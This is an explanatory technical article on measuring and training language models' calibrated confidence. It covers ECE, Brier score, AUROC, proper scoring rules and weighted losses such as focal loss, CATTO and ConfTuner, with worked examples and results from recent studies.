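# Training a model's confidence to match its correctness: weighted losses, contrastive objectives and their limits

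## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). All were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, and nothing in the replies marked them as guesses.

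A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. No model is right every time, so users can reasonably want it to give lower confidence to the answers most likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A doctor can use calibrated confidence to decide which answers to check, and an automated system can use it to decide when to search for evidence or hand the case to a person.

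Developers rarely publish calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. The paper offers this count as an illustration, not a full survey.

### Where the number comes from

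Researchers read a language model's confidence in three main ways.

**Probability of the answer's tokens.** A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x* is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so researchers often take the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean probability per token. For tasks that allow only a few labels, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the allowed labels. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same claim can be worded in different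 ways. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability between them, so each answer's probability depends on its wording as well as on how likely the claim is to be right.

**Probability of "Yes".** To get round this, Xie and colleagues let the model answer and then ask it whether the answer is correct, yes or no. In their example the question is which American-born Sinclair won the 1930 Nobel Prize for Literature, and the answer is Sinclair Lewis. Confidence is then

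P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

read from the first token of the reply. If "Yes" had probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, confidence would be 0.75. Some researchers use "True" in place of "Yes"; the method is otherwise the same.

**Stated confidence** is a number the model writes as part of its answer, such as "80%". Reading it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the only one of the three that ordinary users see.

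Different ways of reading a model's confidence can give very different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies which number the researchers read and how they read it.

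### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*,

Pr(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of calibration to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 1982 described a weather forecaster as calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer given with 90% confidence does not show that a model is miscalibrated, because one in ten such answers should be wrong.

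*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration in mathematics by having ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. An audit removed 13. The model then worked on the remaining 87 for about three weeks and settled nine.

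| Stated confidence | Conjectures | Mean confidence | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the one before it. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here every point lies far below the diagonal, although the last one is based on a single conjecture and provides almost no evidence.

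Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* the total. Zero is perfect. For the conjectures ECE is 0.513, practically the same as the difference between the mean confidence of 0.617 and the success rate of 0.103, because all the bins err in the same direction. Where some bins err upwards and others downwards, the overall averages can match while ECE stays high.

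Studies usually find that models are overconfident, but some models are underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a preprint from the company Toryx, reports both results on the same set of chart-reading questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 84.3% of them correctly with a mean stated confidence of 97.8 out of 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 97.1% correctly with a mean of 89.3. The gap can be much wider on a hard task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that when models had to name the author of an anonymous text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time, while the Claude models were again underconfident.

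ECE also depends on how confidence is read from the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked the chat version of the small open model Qwen3 4B how confident it was in each option of a large set of multiple-choice questions. ECE was 0.214 when they read the probability of "True" and 0.654 when the model stated a percentage. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, combined the probabilities of "True" and "False" with a check on whether the model's reasoning was consistent. On a set of scientific claims, Gemini-2.5-Pro's ECE was 0.129 with this method and 0.235 with its stated confidence.

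ECE has two known weaknesses. Its value depends on how researchers draw the bins, and some use ten of equal width while others use ten with equal numbers of answers. A model can also get an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Its confidence then doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

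### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecast of 0.5 for every case scores 0.25. The conjecture forecasts scored 0.351, which is worse than this constant forecast. Someone who knew the success rate in advance and assigned a probability of 0.103 to every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

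AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

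On the conjectures, AUROC was 0.714, which is a rough estimate because the model settled only nine of them. The forecasts were very inaccurate as probabilities but still of some use for deciding where to start. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or above, and five of the other 70. Confidence can also rank wrong answers above correct ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 across four open model families, whose stated confidence was higher on fabrications than on correct facts.

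### Ten answers, two models

These measures can give very different results. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Model A states a confidence of 0.70 every time. Model B states 0.99 on the seven right answers and 0.90 on the three wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on right answers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.90 |
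| ECE | 0 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Model A's ten answers form one group with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so ECE is zero. All 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21.

Model B ranks all 21 pairs correctly. With the two confidence levels in separate bins, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. With both levels in a single bin from 0.9 to 1.0, the ECE drops to 0.263, an example of the binning problem. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.90²) / 10 = 0.243.

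Which model is better depends on how it will be used. Model A's average confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence scores are useless for picking out errors. Model B is badly overconfident whenever it is wrong, but a user who knew where to set the threshold could discard every answer below 0.95 and be left with seven correct ones. The level of confidence and how it ranks answers are separate properties. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, distinguishes them as absolute calibration and failure prediction, and therefore reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

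Model B's confidence is easier to correct. Relabelling its 0.99 as 1 and its 0.90 as 0 would make its confidence match its correctness perfectly on these ten questions. No relabelling can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because the model gives them all the same number. A training method that improves ranking therefore does something that correcting the numbers afterwards cannot.

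The Brier score mixes the two properties, and one can separate them again. Write a(c) for the accuracy among answers with confidence *c*. Then

Brier = average of (c − a(c))² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The first average penalizes a wrong confidence level. The second measures the uncertainty that remains after sorting the answers by confidence, and statisticians call reducing it refinement. Model A's 0.21 comes entirely from the second average and Model B's 0.243 entirely from the first, so two models with nearly equal Brier scores can have opposite faults.

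### Proper scoring rules, and a test for any loss

Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. How a loss affects calibration depends on which confidence makes that loss smallest.

Suppose an answer has true probability *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *c*. If the loss is L₁(c) when the answer is right and L₀(c) when it is wrong, the expected loss is

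p × L₁(c) + (1 − p) × L₀(c)

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when *c* = *p*, and strictly proper if no other value of *c* does as well. To test a loss, we find the *c* that minimises its expected value for each *p* and compare that *c* with *p*.

The expected Brier loss is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Its derivative with respect to c is 2(c − p), which is zero at c = p, so the expected loss is lowest when the reported confidence equals p. Any other report raises the expected loss by exactly (c − p)². Absolute error does not have this property. Its expected value, p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, is linear in c, so its minimum is at c = 0 or c = 1. With p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

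| Loss | If right | If wrong | Confidence that minimises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − c)² | c² | c = p |
| Logarithmic | −ln c | −ln(1 − c) | c = p |
| Absolute error | 1 − c | c | 1 if p > 0.5, 0 if p < 0.5 |
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | any c |

The Brier and logarithmic losses are minimised by the same confidence, but the logarithmic loss is much larger for confident wrong answers. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence has a Brier loss of 0.98 and a logarithmic loss of 4.6. If the confidence is 1, the logarithmic loss for a wrong answer is infinite.

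A loss whose minimiser is not *p* may still be useful. If the minimiser always rises with *p*, the confidences rank answers in the right order, and a later correction can recover *p*. If the minimiser is flat over a range of *p*, as with absolute error, answers with *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.95 get the same confidence, and no later correction of that confidence can separate them.

The test finds where training would end with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to report any *c*, but real training only approaches this. The test also assumes the answer is fixed, while some training methods can change the answer as well as the confidence.

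### The training methods in the background

Nearly every language model starts with likelihood training, which teaches it to give high probability to text that people wrote. The loss is cross-entropy, the sum of −ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the text. This is the logarithmic loss extended from two outcomes to many, and it passes the same test. If 70% of the continuations in the training text are a certain word, the loss is smallest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.7. But because the model matches frequency in the text, it can also give high probability to a popular misconception.

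Reinforcement learning on correctness, the last row of the table above, comes later in training. The model samples answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. The reward does not depend on stated confidence, so it does not favour 0.7 over 0.99. Kalai and colleagues observe that such marking also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

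Preference optimisation, in the common form known as DPO (direct preference optimisation), works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Let r(y) be the probability the model now gives a response divided by the probability it gave before this training. The loss is

−ln σ(β × ln(r(y_w) / r(y_l)))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength. Only the ratio between the two responses counts, and the loss keeps falling as that ratio grows. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning and DPO both produce overconfidence because they push probability towards the favoured answer instead of matching it to a frequency.

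Researchers have to measure calibration on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training and tuning. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested a small confidence estimator both on held-out data and under distribution shift, which is a difference between the questions a model was trained on and those it is asked in use. They trained the estimator, which was for models that answer questions about images, on 20,000 questions from one dataset. They then tested it on 12,568 held-out questions from that dataset and on six other datasets, including medical images and financial charts.

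### Four approaches

Weighted losses penalize confident wrong answers more than other errors. Proper scoring rules can serve as a reward for the confidence a model states. Contrastive and ranking terms push a right answer's score or internal representation away from a wrong one's. Researchers also combine these methods. For example, Khanmohammadi and colleagues use a loss that adds a weighted cross-entropy, a Brier penalty and a ranking term. The alternative to all of these is to train the model with ordinary likelihood and rescale its confidence afterward.

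## Penalising confident wrong answers more heavily

A network that trains long enough on the same examples gets nearly all of them right. After that, the cross-entropy loss can fall further only if the network raises the probabilities it gives to the correct answers towards 1, so its confidence comes to match its accuracy on the training examples. It is right less often on new questions, so it is overconfident on them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew attention to this overconfidence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Language models can become more overconfident later in training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues observe in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) that models are typically well calibrated after pre-training and become poorly calibrated after training on human preferences.

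Confident errors also do the most harm. If a hospital sends every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor, the doctor will review an error made with confidence 0.6 but not one made with confidence 0.95. A weighted loss penalises confident errors more heavily during training, when the network can still change how it tells hard questions from easy ones.

Some of these losses penalise confidence in wrong answers, some shrink the loss on answers the model already gets right, and others penalise the absolute gap between confidence and correctness. We can test each one as in the previous section, by finding the confidence *c* that minimises the expected loss for a given true probability *p*. We assume there are two possible answers and *c* is the confidence in the more likely one, so *c* lies between 0.5 and 1.

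### A penalty equal to the confidence

The simplest version adds the confidence itself to the loss whenever the answer is wrong:

loss = α × c × [1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if right] + β × cross-entropy

*The Confidence Paradox* (2025) uses a loss of this form for models that answer questions about documents. A wrong answer with confidence 0.95 costs an extra 0.95α, and a right answer costs nothing extra. The expected loss is

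α(1 − p)c − β[p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)]

and its slope is zero where

α(1 − p) − βp/c + β(1 − p)/(1 − c) = 0

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the equation for p = 0.9 reduces to c² − 6c + 4.5 = 0, which gives c ≈ 0.88. The same values of α and β give c ≈ 0.55 for p = 0.7. For p = 0.6 the solution is 0.41, which is below the allowed minimum of 0.50, so the best confidence is 0.50.

The distortion is therefore 2 points at 0.9 but 15 points at 0.7. Worse, every *p* from 0.5 up to two thirds has the same optimal confidence of 0.50, so an answer that is right about half the time gets the same confidence as one that is right 65% of the time. A heavier penalty widens this range, which reaches up to *p* = 0.86 when α is ten times β.

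The penalty is also weakest on highly confident errors, the ones it is meant to correct. A network produces raw scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities, and training adjusts these scores. When the model is wrong with confidence *c*, cross-entropy lowers the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's with strength βc, and the penalty adds αc(1 − c). At c = 0.6 these are 0.30 and 0.24, so the penalty nearly doubles the effect. At c = 0.99 they are 0.495 and 0.0099, so it adds only 2%. The penalty adds so little here because softmax is almost flat near 1, where even a large change in the scores barely changes the confidence.

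If an overfitted network gets every training example right, the penalty is zero on all of them, even if the network is badly overconfident on new questions. The penalty can only work while the network still makes mistakes on its training data, or on examples that developers kept out of the main training.

### Focal loss

Focal loss does not depend on errors in the training data, because it changes the loss on right answers too. If *u* is the probability the model gives to the true answer, the loss is

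−(1 − u)^γ × ln u

where the exponent γ is zero or more. With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an answer that is right with confidence 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.01, and an answer that is wrong with confidence 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.81. Under cross-entropy the wrong answer costs 22 times as much as the right one. Under focal loss it costs about 1,770 times as much, so the network gains very little by moving a right answer from 0.9 to 0.99.

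Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced the loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), and others adopted it for data in which some classes are much rarer than the rest. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues reported in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks Using Focal Loss* (2020) that it also made networks' confidence more reliable.

That result is odd given the theory. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With γ = 2, the confidence that minimises the loss is about 0.58 when the true probability is 0.7, and about 0.69 when it is 0.9. They also proved that, for any γ above zero, a loss-minimising confidence between 0.5 and 1 is too low. With many possible answers, it can instead be too high. For γ = 2, their theorem implies overconfidence when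 the top answer's probability is below about 0.10 and underconfidence when it is above about 0.30. Between those values, the direction of the error depends on the other answers.

Focal loss still keeps the answers in the right order, so at its optimum the model picks the same answer as it would with the true probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also give a formula that recovers those probabilities. For two answers it comes to

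p = h(c) / (h(c) + h(1 − c)), with h(v) = v / ((1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) × v ln v)

and for γ = 2 it turns 0.58 back into 0.70.

With two possible answers, focal loss distorts the probabilities by dividing an answer's log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by a roughly constant factor across nearly the whole range of *p*. The factor is about 1.8 for γ = 1, 2.7 for γ = 2 and 3.6 for γ = 3. Temperature scaling also divides the log-odds by a constant, but it fits the constant to held-out data, while focal loss in effect fixes it before anyone has measured how overconfident the network is.

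### Absolute error and the bound on ECE

As the previous section showed, absolute error is smallest at full confidence whenever *p* is above 0.5. At p = 0.7 the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4c, which keeps falling until c = 1. The penalty on wrong answers alone would favour the lowest possible confidence, but right answers are more common here, so the penalty on them outweighs it. If we add absolute error to cross-entropy with equal weight, the optimal confidence for p = 0.7 rises to 0.77.

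Researchers use the loss anyway because it is an upper bound on ECE. ECE averages the outcomes at each confidence level before measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy, so right and wrong answers partly cancel out. Absolute error measures the gap for each answer before averaging, so its average cannot be smaller than ECE. *Refine and Align* (2025), which trains models that answer questions about images, builds its loss on this bound and combines it with focal loss. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same bound when training language models on preferences.

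A bound and the quantity below it can have their minima in different places. *Refine and Align* gives an example in which ECE is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3. Suppose the model states 0.9 on every answer and is right 60% of the time, and compare two other confidences it could have stated:

| Confidence | ECE | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

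Perfect calibration gives the highest absolute error of the three, and certainty gives the lowest. Parikh and colleagues derive the exact difference between the two columns, which for accuracy *p* at confidence *c* is

2 × min{p(1 − c), c(1 − p)}

They argue that if this difference is small or roughly independent of the model, minimising absolute error is effectively the same as minimising ECE. In the example, the difference is 0.48 for the calibrated model and zero for the certain one, so the condition fails when the model is unsure. The condition holds when the model can nearly always tell whether it is right, because *p* is then close to 0 or 1 and an optimal confidence of 0 or 1 is nearly correct.

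### Why a loss with the wrong optimum can still help

The table gives the confidence that minimises each loss, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 for the penalty and γ = 2 for focal loss.

| True probability | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Focal loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1 |
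| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1 |

Cross-entropy has its optimum at the true probability and focal loss does not, but an overfitted network does not output the optimum. If overfitting multiplies the log-odds by 2.7, a network trained with cross-entropy outputs 0.91 when the true probability is 0.70. Focal loss has its optimum at 0.58 in this case, and the same inflation raises that to 0.70. The two biases cancel, so the network trained with focal loss is calibrated. Charoenphakdee and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for why Mukhoti and colleagues saw better calibration with focal loss, even though it is not a proper loss.

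The offset depends on how much the network overfits, which changes with the amount of data, the size of the network and the length of training. If more data cuts the inflation to a factor of 1.5, confidence is 0.78 with cross-entropy and 0.62 with focal loss, so the exponent that fixed the first network makes the second network underconfident. Developers therefore have to retune the exponent or the penalty weight on held-out data whenever the training changes.

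The confidence penalty is harder to tune this way because it distorts confidence unevenly. It barely changes the confidence of answers with a true probability of 0.9 or more, and it flattens the confidence of all those below two thirds. Absolute error cannot offset overfitting on answers that are more likely right than wrong, because it also raises their confidence. It does lower confidence when the top answer is more likely wrong than right, which can happen on hard questions with several options.

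### A correctness-aware loss for a finished classifier

*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) adjusts an image classifier's confidence after training, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. A second, very small network, with five nodes in each hidden layer, produces a temperature for each image, and the classifier's scores are divided by that temperature. This changes the confidence but never the answer. The loss is the distance between the adjusted confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

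The argument for this loss is based on near misses, where the true class ranks just behind a wrong one. In the paper's example, a classifier gives a cat picture's true class a probability of 0.412 and a wrong class 0.455. A calibrator trained with cross-entropy raises the wrong class to 0.538 by lowering the temperature. This moves probability from all the minor classes to the top two, so the true class also gains and cross-entropy falls. The correctness-aware loss depends only on the top answer, which is wrong, so its calibrator lowers that answer's confidence to 0.292. One image cannot show which calibrator is better calibrated, but it shows how training with cross-entropy can raise confidence in a wrong answer when only the temperature can change.

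The optimum of this loss depends on which distance it uses. The theoretical part of the paper uses the absolute distance, whose optimum is an extreme confidence. The experiments use what the paper calls the ℓ2 distance. If that means the squared gap, the loss is the Brier score of the top answer and its optimum is the true probability that the answer is correct.

The small network also needs some evidence about whether the answer is right. It gets this from the classifier's probabilities on rotated, grey and recoloured copies of the image, since a classifier that changes its mind when the picture is rotated is more likely to be wrong. To isolate the effect of the loss, we can compare calibrators that receive the same copies and differ only in the loss. These figures are averages over ten classifiers:

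| Test images | Calibrator's loss | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out half | Cross-entropy | 0.034 | 0.129 | 0.854 |
| | Correctness-aware | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.874 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | Cross-entropy | 0.068 | 0.129 | 0.887 |
| | Correctness-aware | 0.072 | 0.118 | 0.905 |
| ObjectNet (odd angles and backgrounds) | Cross-entropy | 0.209 | 0.183 | 0.785 |
| | Correctness-aware | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.793 |

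On the first two sets, the correctness-aware loss gives slightly worse ECE but better Brier scores and better ranking, as one would expect from a loss that separates the confidence of right and wrong answers. On ObjectNet, where the uncalibrated classifiers had an ECE of 0.312, it gives half the ECE that cross-entropy does. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all images, left AUROC almost unchanged on all three sets.

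### CATTO: absolute error inside preference training

CATTO (Calibration Aware Token-level Training Objective) uses absolute error in training language models. Parikh and colleagues argue that because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, the probabilities themselves can drift to extremes. They add a term that acts on each token's probability.

At each position in a response, *c* is the probability of the model's top token. The natural target would be 1 if that token matches the training text and 0 if not, but this target jumps between two values and gives training no slope to follow. CATTO replaces it with a smooth stand-in computed from the model's own probabilities:

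z = σ(q − r)

Here *q* is the probability of the token in the training text, *r* is the probability of its strongest rival, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The calibration term is the average over all tokens of

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

and the full loss is

DPO loss + λ × (term on the preferred response + term on the rejected response)

with λ = 0.1. On the rejected response, 1 − z takes the place of *z*, because that response is wrong.

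The stand-in *z* = σ(*q* − *r*) always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, because *q* − *r* lies between −1 and 1. Parikh and colleagues describe it as close to 1 when the model strongly favours the correct token, but even a token that the model predicts correctly with near certainty gets a target of only 0.73.

They are also wrong that the calibration term has its unique minimum at c = z, or at the true probability of being right if that probability replaces *z*. With z = 0.7 the term equals 0.7 − 0.4c, the same falling line as before, so its minimum is at c = 1. The paper's appendix contradicts the claim by deriving a constant slope of 1 − 2z and by proving that minimising absolute error on right-or-wrong outcomes drives confidence to 0 or 1. Another proof in the appendix does put the minimum at *z*, but for the loss |c − z|, which is not the one they train with. Letting *z* change along with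 *c* during training doesn't help either. With two answers, the expected term on a preferred response is still lowest at c = 1 whenever the likelier answer has a true probability above 0.5.

Any improvement in calibration must therefore come from something other than the optimum of this term. One possible source is the rejected responses. The term raises the model's confidence in the tokens it favours in a right response and lowers its confidence in those it favours in a wrong one. If the two responses begin with the same words, these effects roughly cancel there, so the term acts mainly where the responses differ, including the final answer. This explanation is untested because Parikh and colleagues report no run without the term on rejected responses.

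#### Results on the datasets it was trained for

Parikh and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on five tasks framed as multiple-choice questions. The tasks were picking the better response (Reward Bench 2), picking the better summary (TLDR), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and ANLI), and answering questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). DeepSeek-R1 wrote several responses to each training question, and the researchers used the correct ones as preferred examples and the incorrect ones as rejected examples. The trained model reasons before giving a label, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that label.

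The table shows ECE in points of 0.01, averaged over five runs. Fine-tuning here means further likelihood training on correct responses. Label smoothing takes a tenth of the target probability from the observed token and spreads it across the whole vocabulary. RCFT, from Xiao and colleagues, follows DPO with a round of supervised training that includes a calibration penalty. "DPO + BCE" uses CATTO's stand-in but replaces the absolute error with a cross-entropy term.

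| Method | Reward Bench 2 | SNLI | ANLI | TLDR | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.68 | 25.19 | 24.66 | 28.10 | 25.84 |
| Fine-tuning with label smoothing | 16.19 | 21.44 | 15.76 | 27.70 | 42.20 |
| DPO | 19.41 | 26.74 | 24.72 | 28.51 | 25.86 |
| RCFT | 15.33 | 22.94 | 23.74 | 27.63 | 24.83 |
| DPO + BCE | 15.78 | 20.26 | 24.19 | 26.66 | 23.85 |
| DPO + CATTO | 15.10 | 19.13 | 22.50 | 25.97 | 23.31 |

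CATTO lowers ECE by 2.22 to 7.61 points compared with DPO, but by only 0.22 to 1.24 points compared with the better of RCFT and DPO + BCE on each dataset. The second comparison leaves out methods without preference training. One of these, label smoothing, has an ECE almost 7 points lower than CATTO's on ANLI at nearly the same accuracy, although it performs very poorly on CommonsenseQA.

The small gains over the best baseline could be chance. Parikh and colleagues report the spread of ECE across the five runs, but they label it as variance in the tables and describe it as standard deviation in the main text. Even if the figures are variances, the more favourable reading, a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent puts all five gains below two standard errors. The gains over DPO are less likely to be chance, especially the 7.61 points on SNLI.

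Using absolute error also seems to matter less than adding some calibration term. On four of the five datasets, DPO + BCE achieves between 73% and 85% of CATTO's improvement over DPO. The cross-entropy term in DPO + BCE does have its minimum at the stand-in target when that target is held fixed, so the two methods reach similar results despite having very different optima.

All the models remain badly calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, CATTO is right 73% of the time, with an ECE of 23 points. If all of this calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence is about 96%, down from about 99% under DPO. A user who sends answers with confidence below 90% to a person for review would probably still miss many of the wrong ones.

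CATTO's clearest advantage over RCFT is its shorter training time, which was 76 to 135 minutes on one processor, compared with 1,410 to 2,909 minutes for RCFT.

The table's comparison with plain DPO is imperfect because the amount of training differs. Parikh and colleagues ran DPO for six passes over its data, but ran CATTO for two passes over a sample of 500 preference pairs. They note that CATTO works best when they limit both the passes and the pairs. Since longer training can itself raise confidence, some of the gain over DPO may come from stopping earlier. A DPO run with the same 500 pairs and two passes would show how much, but the paper does not include one. The tests on datasets the model had not trained on, with reported gains over DPO of 1.46 to 10.44 points, also lack this control.

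## Rewarding stated confidence with proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules should remove the retuning that weighted losses need. A model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right, whatever the data or the length of training, so developers can train on the score directly.

The expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest at c = p. The expected logarithmic score is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope is

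p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)

This is zero only where p(1 − c) = c(1 − p), which again means c = p. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so the point is a maximum.

The two rules penalize misstated confidence differently. When p = 0.7, stating 0.99 instead of 0.9 roughly doubles the excess loss under the Brier score, from 0.04 to 0.08, but increases it fivefold under the logarithmic score, from 0.15 to 0.78.

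Proper rules also let a model learn to state its confidence without confidence labels. Nobody can label a question with the model's true chance of answering it correctly, so there is no target such as 70% to train on. A proper rule needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer, because over many answers the marks average to *p*.

A reward can combine the Brier score with correctness. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pay the model y − (c − y)². For an answer with p = 0.7:

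| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The expected reward is p² − (c − p)², where c is the model's stated confidence and p is the probability that its answer is correct. Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers the expected reward, which is at most p².

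### ConfTuner: a Brier score over confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the Brier score in supervised training. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" and a whole number from 0 to 100. Just before the number, the model has a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. ConfTuner takes the scores of the 101 number tokens, turns them into probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀, and computes

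loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4, and its answer is wrong. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586, and training shifts probability from "90" towards "50". Cross-entropy would need a target number, and if the target were 67, it would treat 66 and 6 as equally wrong.

For answers with a true probability *p* of being right, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + Σᵢ qᵢ(i/100 − p)². Li and colleagues prove that this loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number *i* for which i/100 is nearest *p*. With p = 0.667, the model should always write 67.

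They trained three open models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually take several reasoning steps. They compared ConfTuner with two earlier training methods, SaySelf and LACIE, and with averaging the confidence from three prompts. SaySelf trains on confidence estimates based on how consistent a model's repeated answers are. LACIE uses preference training with a second model as the listener. The table gives ECE on HotpotQA's evaluation questions.

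| Model | Before training | Best other method | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.295 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.421 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.103 |

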